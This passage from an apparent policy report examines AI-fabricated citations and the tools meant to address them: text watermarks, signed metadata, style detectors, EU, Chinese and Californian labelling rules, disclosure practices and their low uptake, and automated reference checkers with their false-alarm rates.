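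The wording on the slide is unchanged, so the share of green tokens is still 65 per cent, but 40 tokens are too few to rule out luck. At that share, z equals 0.3 times the square root of the number of tokens, T, so z reaches 4 at about 178 tokens. If rewording halves the surplus of green tokens, the test needs four times as many tokens. In the last row, a detector could find the passage by testing the document in pieces, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

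Scattered edits weaken the watermark more than the second row shows, because each token determines the lists for the next one. Changing one word therefore affects how two words are counted. Translating the text or summarizing it in new words replaces every token.

These examples assume a fairly weak mark. In one experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green ones on average, which gives a z-score of 8.4, and the test caught 98.4 per cent of the passages. Rewording half of such a passage would leave about 130 green tokens, just enough for the test to detect the mark. A strong mark in a long text can therefore survive substantial editing. But that experiment used a small model from 2022. Larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for a watermark to influence the choice.

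### Why citations hardly carry a mark

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates the problem with a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice of words for the watermark to influence. The same is true of an author's surname, a journal title or a page number. Factual passages generally carry a weaker watermark than prose with freer wording.

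An invented reference may leave more room for a watermark than a real one, because a model that doesn't know the volume number has many plausible numbers to choose from. This is conjecture, and the extra room probably wouldn't help much. A 30-token reference with 65 per cent of its tokens green would score only 1.6, and people are more likely to reformat references than any other part of a document.

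An AI edit can leave very little watermarked text. Maxim Topaz's manuscript, for example, gained its one fabricated source during an AI polish. Anthropic writes that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected. One added reference would hardly make detection easier. The watermark may be slightly easier to detect when a model misrepresents a source, because the false description of a case or study often appears in a paragraph that the model phrased freely.

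### Twenty million Gemini answers

Google was the first company to put a text watermark into a large public chatbot. Its method, SynthID-Text, picks words by a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with a three-round example. The software draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. For each round, it uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a random-looking score of 0 or 1. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score goes through, with ties broken at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

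If only one word fits, it takes all eight places and wins whatever the scores are. When several words fit, high-scoring ones win more often. A detector with the key can recompute the scores and average them over the text. Watermarked text should average higher than ordinary text, which should average about 0.5. In the version Google uses, averaged over many keys, each word wins as often as the model would have chosen it without the watermark. This is the main advantage over a green list, which slightly changes how often the model chooses each word.

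To test whether users would notice a watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini's queries to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to an ordinary one. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent, which could be due to chance. Raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side had no preference. Google then adopted the watermark for Gemini.

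The trial showed that a watermark need not make writing worse, at least for Gemini's users. It didn't test whether the mark could still be detected in a consultant's report a month later. To test detection, Dathathri and colleagues used smaller public models. They mainly reported results at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unwatermarked texts, about 300 times as many as a z threshold of 4 does. They write that editing and paraphrasing weaken the mark, and that it can't identify text from developers who don't use it. Watermarks are also hard to enforce on open models that people run on their own computers.

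Anthropic uses a version of the same method. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its current models and many older ones now watermark their text everywhere, although some older ones may not do so reliably if a programmer changes certain settings. But only selected organisations can run the detector, such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and some companies that need to check their own output. A patient with a strange letter or a client with a consultant's report can't check it on a public web page.

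Each developer also has its own key. A test for Claude's watermark can't detect text from Gemini, so someone who doesn't know which model an intermediary used has to ask every developer. If ten detectors each independently flagged 1 per cent of human texts by mistake, nearly 10 per cent of human texts would set off at least one of them. Stricter thresholds would avoid this but miss more of the edited text.

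### What a signed file loses in pasting

*Signed metadata* is information about a file's origin, attached to the file and protected by a digital signature. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and camera makers and photo-editing programs use it too. The program that makes a file adds a note of what produced it, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs the note and code together. If anyone later changes the contents, the code no longer matches and the check fails. Checking a signature doesn't rely on statistics, as detecting a watermark does, and a valid signature practically never appears by accident.

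A C2PA signature suits a finished file that nobody needs to alter, such as an image or a PDF. But most of the text discussed here was either copied out of its file or never in one. If someone copies two paragraphs from a signed PDF into a legal brief, the signature stays in the PDF and the judge won't see it. OpenAI warns that C2PA data can also be lost through uploads, format changes and screenshots.

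Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for marking AI content agree to preserve existing metadata and to prohibit users from deliberately removing it. That prohibition is aimed at deception, so it doesn't cover a paralegal who loses the metadata by pasting a paragraph into a draft.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, compared the options for text and concluded that no single method meets all the requirements of EU law. Someone can misuse a mark that survives editing by altering the text and leaving the mark in place, so that the developer appears responsible for the change. Signatures prevent this but are easy to lose. A surviving mark can also mislead readers by accident. If an officer adds a wrong detail to an AI-drafted police report, a detector may still link the report to the AI, and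 the officer's mistake will look like a hallucination.

Puccetti suggests metadata for sensitive material such as AI-generated medical documents. That makes sense where one hospital controls both the AI tool and the record system, because it can require the record system to keep the metadata the tool attaches. He also discusses logging, in which a developer stores its model's output and checks suspicious text against it. A single invented case name is so distinctive that a log could in principle find it, which a watermark can't. But the developer would have to keep an enormous number of people's conversations with the chatbot, or at least the model's half of them, which would put their privacy at risk.

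### Software that guesses from style

Detection programs such as Pangram and GPTZero look for phrasing that is more common in AI text. They don't need a developer's key, so they can be used on output from any model, watermarked or not. But they may mistake a person's writing for AI text if it happens to use similar phrasing.

Early detectors were poor. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, about six months after announcing that it caught 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, published the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by people taking a language test. On average, the detectors attributed 61 per cent of these essays to AI. Language learners and language models both tend to use simple, predictable wording.

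The better commercial detectors seem to have improved a lot. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three of them and one open-source detector on a large collection of human and AI text. Pangram's false-positive and false-negative rates were both close to zero, and all three commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. But each test passage was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, while a brief or a report often mixes the two.

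The reliability of a flag also depends on how many of the tested documents were written by people. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 reports, of which 100 are mostly AI prose, and its detector catches 95 of those. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 900, nine of the 104 flagged reports, or about one in 12, are human work. If it wrongly flagged 9 per cent, as OpenAI's old detector did, nearly half of the flagged reports would be human work.

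In June 2026, the experts who wrote the EU's code said this kind of detection was "not deemed mature enough" to satisfy the law. That may be harsh on the best current products, but a legal standard has to work for text from every model and every kind of writer. Style also doesn't help identify two invented references in a human-written report, because a reference has hardly any style.

### Who has to mark text?

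The most ambitious law is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. It requires companies that offer AI systems generating text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format" and that software can detect it as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amending regulation gave systems already on the market more time (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), but that grace period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A company that doesn't comply now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

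The law requires marks to be effective and robust only as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. Files that can hold metadata generally need both a signature and a watermark. Free-form text, the kind people copy from a chat window, can't hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Companies may restrict the text detector to verified experts for now, because its results could mislead other people.

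The code doesn't require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the drafters had discussed this threshold with major developers and thought a watermark could harm the writing in shorter text. A chatbot's answer that consists of four references, or of the text for one slide, can therefore be entirely unmarked and still comply.

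Article 50(2) also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but Puccetti notes that it doesn't define such assistance. Deloitte in Australia, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Topaz all traced their false references to this sort of help. A general chatbot has to mark its output even when it's used for editing, but a dedicated grammar or formatting tool might be exempt.

Some of the other gaps may soon close. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that signatories of the code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a shared service. Someone with access could then submit a text once instead of asking each developer. The law also has effects outside Europe. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. A separate EU duty applies to those who publish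 AI text.

China's rules put more emphasis on visible labels. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible notice on AI text in many services, including chatbots, and a hidden label in the metadata of files. If a service lets users download or copy the content, the file should include the visible notice. Users can ask for a version without it if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. A visible notice is the only one of these marks that a final reader could notice without special software, but it is also the easiest to leave out when someone copies a paragraph or two.

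California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week of August 2026 as the first EU duties, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. A chatbot's answer that a Los Angeles lawyer pastes into a brief may still carry a watermark because of the EU law.

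### Origin is not accuracy

Supporters present watermarks as a partial solution. Google DeepMind (2024) called SynthID an important building block and "not a silver bullet". The European Commission's official aim is to help people recognise AI content, which should reduce deception and manipulation (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). For honest mistakes, the best argument for watermarks is that people who know where a text came from have a better idea of what to check. A watermark in the outline that K&L Gates received could have warned the firm to check it.

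Watermarks could also settle disputes about AI use. West Midlands Police told Parliament that no AI was involved in the invented football match, and the extent of AI use in KPMG's withdrawn report is still unconfirmed. A strong watermark in a long, lightly edited passage would be good evidence that AI wrote it. However, the text about the match was only a line or two long, and officers had retyped or reworded the intelligence several times.

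The main objection is that a watermark shows where text came from, not whether it is true. As AI use becomes normal, origin becomes less useful for judging accuracy. Suppose the estimated 89 per cent of biomedical papers with signs of AI-assisted writing carried a perfect watermark, and one paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference, as in Topaz's audit. Even if every paper with a fabricated reference were marked, an editor who checked only marked papers would find one in every 247 papers, compared with one in every 277 if they checked all papers.

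The mark also doesn't show what the AI did. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that even proofread or translated human work may trigger it. If a scientist wrote a sound paper in Spanish and had Claude translate it into English, the translation would carry a strong watermark because Claude chose every English word.

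A watermark is probably most useful when text is handed to an organisation that already has a rule about AI and a reason to enforce it. King Features banned AI material but didn't know that its freelancer had used any. The summer reading list described 15 books, which made it long enough to test, and news organisations can apply to use Anthropic's detector. If the freelancer's chatbot had marked its text, King Features could have found out before selling the supplement. Someone would still have had to run the test, and at that point they could also have searched for the first few titles.

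Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. AI text may show no watermark because the model doesn't add one, because somebody rewrote the text, or because it is too short. A client who finds no watermark in a 200-page report has learned almost nothing about its footnotes, and would be worse off if the result persuaded them not to check any.

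## Does disclosing AI use protect readers?

Most readers can't run a watermark detector, so it would be simpler if the person who used AI told them. In a *disclosure*, the intermediary states that they used AI and what they used it for. Some courts, many journals and the EU now require disclosure in certain situations, and California requires it for police reports. Other rules require writers to promise that their sources exist, whether or not they used AI.

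### Where the text came from, or whether it is right

American judges began writing rules on disclosing AI use and checking its output within weeks of the first news about *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023 Stephen Vaden, then a judge at the Court of International Trade, ordered lawyers to name any generative AI program they had used and identify the passages it had drafted. He could then see which passages came from AI, but not whether anyone had checked them. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ordered anyone who had used AI to say so and certify that they had verified every citation.

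The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a similar mix of disclosure and checking. According to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024), filers would have had to certify either that they had drafted the document without generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024) reports that lawyers who commented largely opposed the proposal because they thought the existing rules were good enough. An article in Texas Lawbook added that the certificate could lead to side disputes that hindered legitimate AI use.

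The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, it reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct. It acted on that warning without a special rule in 2026, when, as UNC Law Library notes, it disciplined a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* and described the danger of invented cases.

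Florida has gone furthest in choosing rules about accuracy over rules about disclosure. Several of its local courts had issued differing orders that required filers to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. On 28 May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court (2026) replaced these orders with a single statewide rule (No. SC2026-0673). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing, with or without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require filers to disclose AI use.

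Florida's approach has a large advantage when text passes through several people, because the signer doesn't need to know where it came from. The K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* didn't know that a colleague at another firm had used AI for the outline they copied. Under a rule that required only disclosure, they could have declared in good faith that they had used no AI. But to promise honestly that the cases existed, they would have had to look them up.

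The wording is also strict. A signer in Florida vouches for the general grounds of a document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification. It is unclear whether "accurately cited" means only that the name and page number are right, or also that the case says what it is cited for. The clause applies only to legal authorities, so it wouldn't cover invented scientific papers like those in Jeff Hancock's declaration.

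Requiring a signature doesn't make anyone check. Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief under penalty of perjury without reading the cases. Lawyers already had a duty to check. Florida's rule makes that duty harder to overlook and easier to enforce, but it's too early to know whether lawyers will take it more seriously.

### Europe's duty to label, and who escapes it

The EU's main rule for published text is Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Those who use AI professionally to generate or alter text must disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. AI companies have a separate duty to mark their models' output.

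The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 define public interest broadly, from politics and public health to scientific and cultural developments open to public debate. They define published text more narrowly, as text that a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read, which excludes private correspondence and internal documents. The guidelines include a consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law as an example of text outside the rule. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

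Most of the documents in the cases so far would not have been subject to the EU's disclosure duty (see table). The table applies the duty hypothetically, because most of the cases happened outside the EU and all of them happened before the duty began.

| Document | Published to inform the public? | Would the rule have required a label? |
|---|---|---|
| The brief in *Mata* | No, the lawyers wrote it for the court | No |
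| The London patient's record | No | No |
| The Birmingham police report on Maccabi fans | No, though somebody leaked it | No |
| Deloitte's Australian report | Yes, once the department put it online | Unclear, because Deloitte used the AI and the department published the text |
| The EU cybersecurity agency's threat report | Yes | Not if a competent person had reviewed it and checked its facts |
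| The summer reading list | Yes, if book recommendations count as a matter of public interest | Yes, since apparently nobody had checked it |

The last two rows depend on what counts as review. The Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, with fact-checking as the minimum. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval isn't enough. If somebody uses AI to make a substantive change after the final approval, the exemption no longer applies. That condition addresses the kind of late change that added a fabricated source to Maxim Topaz's manuscript during a final polish.

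A good argument for the exemption is that readers mainly need a text that somebody competent has checked and a name to complain to if it is wrong. The guidelines accordingly say it should be easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. If a newspaper has verified every sentence of an AI-assisted article, a label would do little for readers and could make them trust the newspaper less. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check their texts, since that is how they avoid the label.

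However, publishers initially decide for themselves whether their review was good enough. Nearly every organisation in these cases had a review process and would probably have claimed the exemption in good faith. Without a label, readers can't tell whether the publisher used no AI, checked the AI's work properly, or wrongly believed it had.

### How many writers disclose?

Scientific journals had disclosure rules before the EU did, and most authors seem to ignore them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in *PNAS* in February 2026, examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, and nearly all the rest had no identifiable policy. He and Bu then used word frequencies to estimate the amount of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers, and found that it grew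 at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

That result shows that the policies didn't restrain AI use, but most weren't meant to. A better test of a disclosure rule is how many authors disclose. Among 75,172 full papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 with a statement about using AI for writing, or about one in 1,000. By early 2025 the rate had risen to 0.43 per cent, but the estimated share of AI-assisted papers was about 40 times as high.

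Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70 per cent of the journals had one, that's roughly what we would expect if the policies had no effect on disclosure. (This comparison is rough, because some journals publish many more papers than others.)

The true disclosure rate is probably somewhat higher. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals collect the statement elsewhere in the paper, in a cover letter or through the submission system. Their method also can't distinguish sentences polished by AI from sentences generated by it, and some authors may not have had to declare polishing. In Bradford's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, Glynn, an outside commentator, argues that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends.

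More authors disclose AI use when asked directly, but still not many. In research letters published in *JAMA* in early 2026, Roy Perlis and colleagues found disclosures in 3.3 per cent of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network's journals, and Sara Schroter and colleagues found them in 5.7 per cent of more than 25,000 submissions to BMJ journals, which required authors to answer questions about AI use. Those submissions date from 2024, when fewer researchers used AI, but the share that involved AI was very likely higher than 5.7 per cent even then.

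Abrishami (2026) found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. That month, 6 per cent of the preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked all 152 papers posted in two fields during one week in September. In 53 of them, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. In 8, they reported using it only for things like language or figures, and in 6 they stated that they hadn't used it. The other 85 had no statement. De Bie then wrote to every paper's authors to ask for a statement or suggest improvements. He had received 33 replies when he reported the results, and several authors had promised to add a statement.

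Part of the rise in disclosure in mathematics must come from greater use, because AI became much better at proofs during 2026. But mathematicians may also find disclosure easier. Colleagues are interested when an AI model proves a lemma, and the proof raises a question of credit, whereas having a chatbot tidy a reference list is slightly embarrassing. If so, the high disclosure rate in mathematics is weak evidence of whether a consultant or a lawyer would admit to using AI for chores like tidying references.

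Even a compulsory statement may contain too little detail to help. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist, reviewed submissions for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms that required authors to disclose AI use. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) reports that at least 12 of the 42 submissions he reviewed were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. One got good scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages but not the empty proofs later in the paper. Kretschmer calls the disclosure policy so vague that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it were rarely punished, and few who followed it gave enough detail to be useful.

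### The price of honesty

Writers have a good reason not to disclose AI use. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people that people trust somebody less after learning that they used AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor was 16 per cent lower when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less.

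Schilke and Reimann looked for a way to disclose AI use without losing trust. Changing the wording didn't prevent the loss, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

Being found out reduces trust even more than disclosing does, as the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* explains. That should encourage honesty, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose a writer loses 20 per cent of a client's trust by disclosing and 40 per cent by being found out (the second figure is made up). A writer who thinks only of their own reputation will then disclose if the chance of exposure is above one in two. For most AI-assisted text the chance is probably far lower, so the low disclosure rates in journals are not surprising.

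The penalty falls on the person who discloses AI use, and it's less clear that disclosure changes what readers believe. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some that an AI model wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. The argument moved people's opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels didn't significantly change that effect or how accurate people thought the argument was.

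In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, though the effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers who distrust all labelled headlines equally will reject some facts as well as some errors. Altay and Gilardi also found that people took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article, so part of the distrust came from a misunderstanding that a more specific label could avoid.

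### Do readers check more?

A general loss of trust would matter less if it led readers to look up the sources. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. In this experiment, 40 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. They checked sources more often with either disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered their trust, yet about two-thirds of the participants preferred it.

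This is encouraging, but 40 people is a small group, and in interviews they said they checked mainly because the topic interested them. They also had easy access to the sources. Someone who receives a lawyer's letter with an AI disclosure may want to check the cases but not know how.

Other evidence suggests that knowing about the AI is often not enough. The doctors in Pakistan and the dermatology physicians all knew that their advice came from an AI system, and many still followed it when it was wrong. The intermediaries are an even clearer example. Steven Schwartz knew that ChatGPT had produced his cases, and he passed them on anyway. If the person who typed the question doesn't check the answer, we shouldn't expect much more from a busy reader who sees a disclosure in small print.

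Disclosure could still protect readers indirectly by making the intermediary more careful. In the earlier example with 20 references, checking would save a self-interested intermediary time only if readers exposed more than about one faulty document in 15. If disclosing AI use prompted a few sceptical readers to check the references, and this raised the rate to one in ten, the intermediary would save time by checking first. But the prospect of scrutiny also gives intermediaries a reason not to disclose, so disclosure works best where somebody else can find out that they used AI.

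### What should the statement contain?

The most serious objection to disclosure, which also applies to watermarks, is that readers learn nothing from a label that appears on nearly everything. If the estimate in Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) is right, honest disclosure would put the same sentence at the end of nine in ten biomedical papers.

We can put a limit on how much any label can help. If a is the share of documents that have the label, then

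$$\frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{label})}{P(\text{error})} \le \frac{1}{a}$$

The left side is how many times more likely an error is once the reader sees the label. Labelled documents can't contain more errors than there are in total, so this ratio can't exceed 1/a. If 90 per cent of documents are labelled, a labelled document is at most a ninth more likely than the average document to contain an error. If only 10 per cent are labelled, it could be up to ten times as likely.

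When many authors don't disclose their AI use, readers also learn almost nothing from a missing label. If 90 per cent of papers involve AI but only 5 per cent disclose it, then 89 per cent of the papers without a statement still involve AI.

A useful disclosure specifies what the AI did and what somebody checked afterwards. These details divide documents into smaller groups with very different risks of error. The figures below are for a made-up set of 1,000 reports, 20 of which contain an invented reference.

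| What the statement tells the reader | Reports with this statement | With an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors used AI | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| They used AI to find or format references | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| They did so, and nobody has opened the sources since | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The first statement barely helps a client find faulty reports, since 2 per cent of all the reports have an invented reference. With the third, a client could find four-fifths of the faulty reports by checking 40.

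Mathematicians have given the most thought to what a disclosure statement should contain. De Bie recommends naming the models, the parts of the work they contributed to and what they did there, such as exploring, proving or reviewing. He also wants authors to state explicitly when no AI was involved, and warns that "proofreading" could mean checking either the language or the mathematics. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would have authors list functions such as literature retrieval or drafting, and thinks the public statement should normally describe these rather than advertise a product. For invented references, the function is more useful to know than the product, because a reader who learns only that the authors used GPT-5.6 doesn't know whether it was used for the bibliography.

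Kretschmer discloses in his essay that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, remind him of words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. A careful reader would know to check the bibliography and precedents first. In their disclosure, He and Bu list the tasks they gave to three AI systems and add that human researchers reviewed the results. Neither disclosure shows whether anyone opened every cited source after the last AI edit, which is what a reader worried about false references most needs to know.

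A disclosure that describes how sources were checked is much harder to write without having done the work than one that only mentions AI. If a report states "We used a chatbot to look for studies and format the references, and one of us then opened every source and compared it with the sentence citing it", anyone who finds an invented reference will know that the statement was false. That statement takes perhaps ten seconds longer to read than "We used AI tools in preparing this report". A vague or misplaced statement can do harm, as Deloitte's late disclosure did when it described a different use of AI from the one Deloitte had blamed for the errors.

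Perhaps nobody would want to publish the third statement in the table, but it would be easy to make to a colleague. "These cases came from a chatbot and I haven't looked them up" takes one line in an email. The sender loses little trust if the office allows AI, and the colleague still has time to check. In *Lacey*, a line like this from the lawyer who wrote the outline might have been enough to prompt a check.

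An AI disclosure at the end of a report, like the notice in a chat window, is also easy to lose when somebody copies text from the middle. If the authors had checked that text before publishing, the copy would include their corrections.

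## Which checks catch the errors?

Software can partly check sources, and some scientific conferences already run it on submissions. It catches more errors if it reads the sources as well as finding them, but reading them is much harder.

### From the footnote to the text

The reference checker that Bienz and colleagues built for conference papers does the routine part without AI, so peer reviewers who aren't allowed to use chatbots can still use it. It converts a PDF to plain text, splits the reference list into entries and picks out each entry's title, authors and identifiers. Then it searches up to six indexes, including Crossref and Google Books, and accepts an entry only if the details match a record exactly. A person checks the rest, usually 5 to 10 references per paper. Many of these are real but didn't match, for instance because a preprint's title changed between versions.

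Such a program can settle only the first two kinds of error in the table below.

| Step | Kind of error it can catch | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Search the indexes | Non-existent source | 100% |
| Compare the name with the record | Mismatched name | 100% |
| Find the passage in the text | Misquotation | 95.2% |
| Find the passage's page number | Wrong page | 52.8% |
| Judge whether the text supports the claim | Misrepresented content | 83.2% |

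The last column comes from LePhantomCite, a test Liu and colleagues built from 1,300 short legal excerpts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half. The other 300 are AI-written statements of what a case decided. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could search the web and a free database of court opinions in up to 30 steps per excerpt. It caught 84.4 per cent of the errors, compared with 58.2 per cent without those tools.

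Earlier results on the team's blog were similar, at 82.8 per cent overall and 84.0 per cent for misrepresented content. But GPT-5 caught only 18.2 per cent of the wrong page numbers, which Liu and colleagues attribute to limited access to the official numbers. These often come from commercial publishers' editions, and many free copies of court opinions don't have them. When a copy lacks the number, a better model can sometimes find it quoted elsewhere on the web.

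The perfect score on non-existent cases came from cases that were easier to spot than those a chatbot usually invents. To make sure the planted cases were false, the researchers cited series of law reports that don't exist, whereas a chatbot will usually name a real series. Only 41 per cent of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error, even though errors were far more common in the test than in ordinary briefs. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, was right about 76 per cent of the passages it flagged but caught only 63 per cent of the errors.

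Reading a source can catch errors that a database look-up misses. Wiki Education, which runs programs that bring new editors to Wikipedia, used the AI detector Pangram to pick out 178 suspicious articles by its participants. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7 per cent of them had fake sources. More than two-thirds contained a plausible sentence cited to a real, relevant source that didn't include the information. A look-up would have missed nearly all of these errors because the sources exist. About half the organisation's staff spent a month finding them.

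Showing that a detail is missing from a source is also harder than showing that it is there. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) presents a test with 3,396 claims about court decisions. Some of the claims add a detail, such as the length of a prison sentence, that fits the case but appears nowhere in the decision. No passage contradicts such a claim, so a checker has to read the whole decision before rejecting it.

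### Fifty-four alarms and four inventions

Even an accurate checker will be wrong in most of its alarms if invented references are rare. Suppose that 4 of 1,000 references are invented, which is close to the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, and that a checker catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real ones. It will flag about 4 invented references and 50 real ones, so only one alarm in 14 is right. In general,

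$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of references that are invented, r is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of real references that it wrongly flags.

The checker is therefore useful for choosing which references a person should look up, but not for deciding which papers to reject. At five minutes each, a person could look up the 54 flagged references in four and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000, and would miss an invented one only about once in five batches of 1,000. But a journal that rejected every paper with a flagged reference would reject 92 per cent of sound papers with 50 references each.

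Existing checkers vary widely in how often they raise false alarms. *HALLMARK* tested 13 of them on scientific references, and they wrongly flagged between 4 and 70 per cent of the real ones. The program with the lowest rate only tested whether a reference's DOI (its permanent identifier) worked, and it caught just 22 per cent of the faulty references.

Most of the language models in the test were much worse on recent papers. Without access to a database, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of real references from 2021 to 2023 and 76 per cent of those from 2024 and 2025. It evidently treated unfamiliar papers as fake. This is a serious weakness because new manuscripts are likely to cite new work. Two models with more recent training data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, stayed at 12 and 7 per cent, but they may have seen those papers in training.

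With databases to search, GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references, but its false alarms rose to 48 per cent because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Every database has gaps, and recent papers take time to appear. *HALLMARK* recommends flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or the details conflict, and sending doubtful cases to a person.

The best arrangement used a rule-based program first and a language model only for references the program couldn't settle. It caught 99 per cent of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of the real ones. The researchers developed the program and the test together, so we should treat these results as a best case. Even at these rates, if 4 in every 1,000 references were invented, only about one in ten flagged references would be an invented one.

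ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions. ICLR reported a significant number of false alarms and rejected papers only after confirming that a reference was invented. This confirmation is essential because an alarm is in effect an accusation against a named author.

### Traces of a chatbot

Outsiders have sometimes recognised AI text after publication by technical markers left in it. The best-known is "oaicite", which ChatGPT users have found in its output. The Washington Post, in an article carried by the Daily Herald, found "oaicite" attached to web addresses in the *Make America Healthy Again* report, whose 522 footnotes also included at least 37 repeats.

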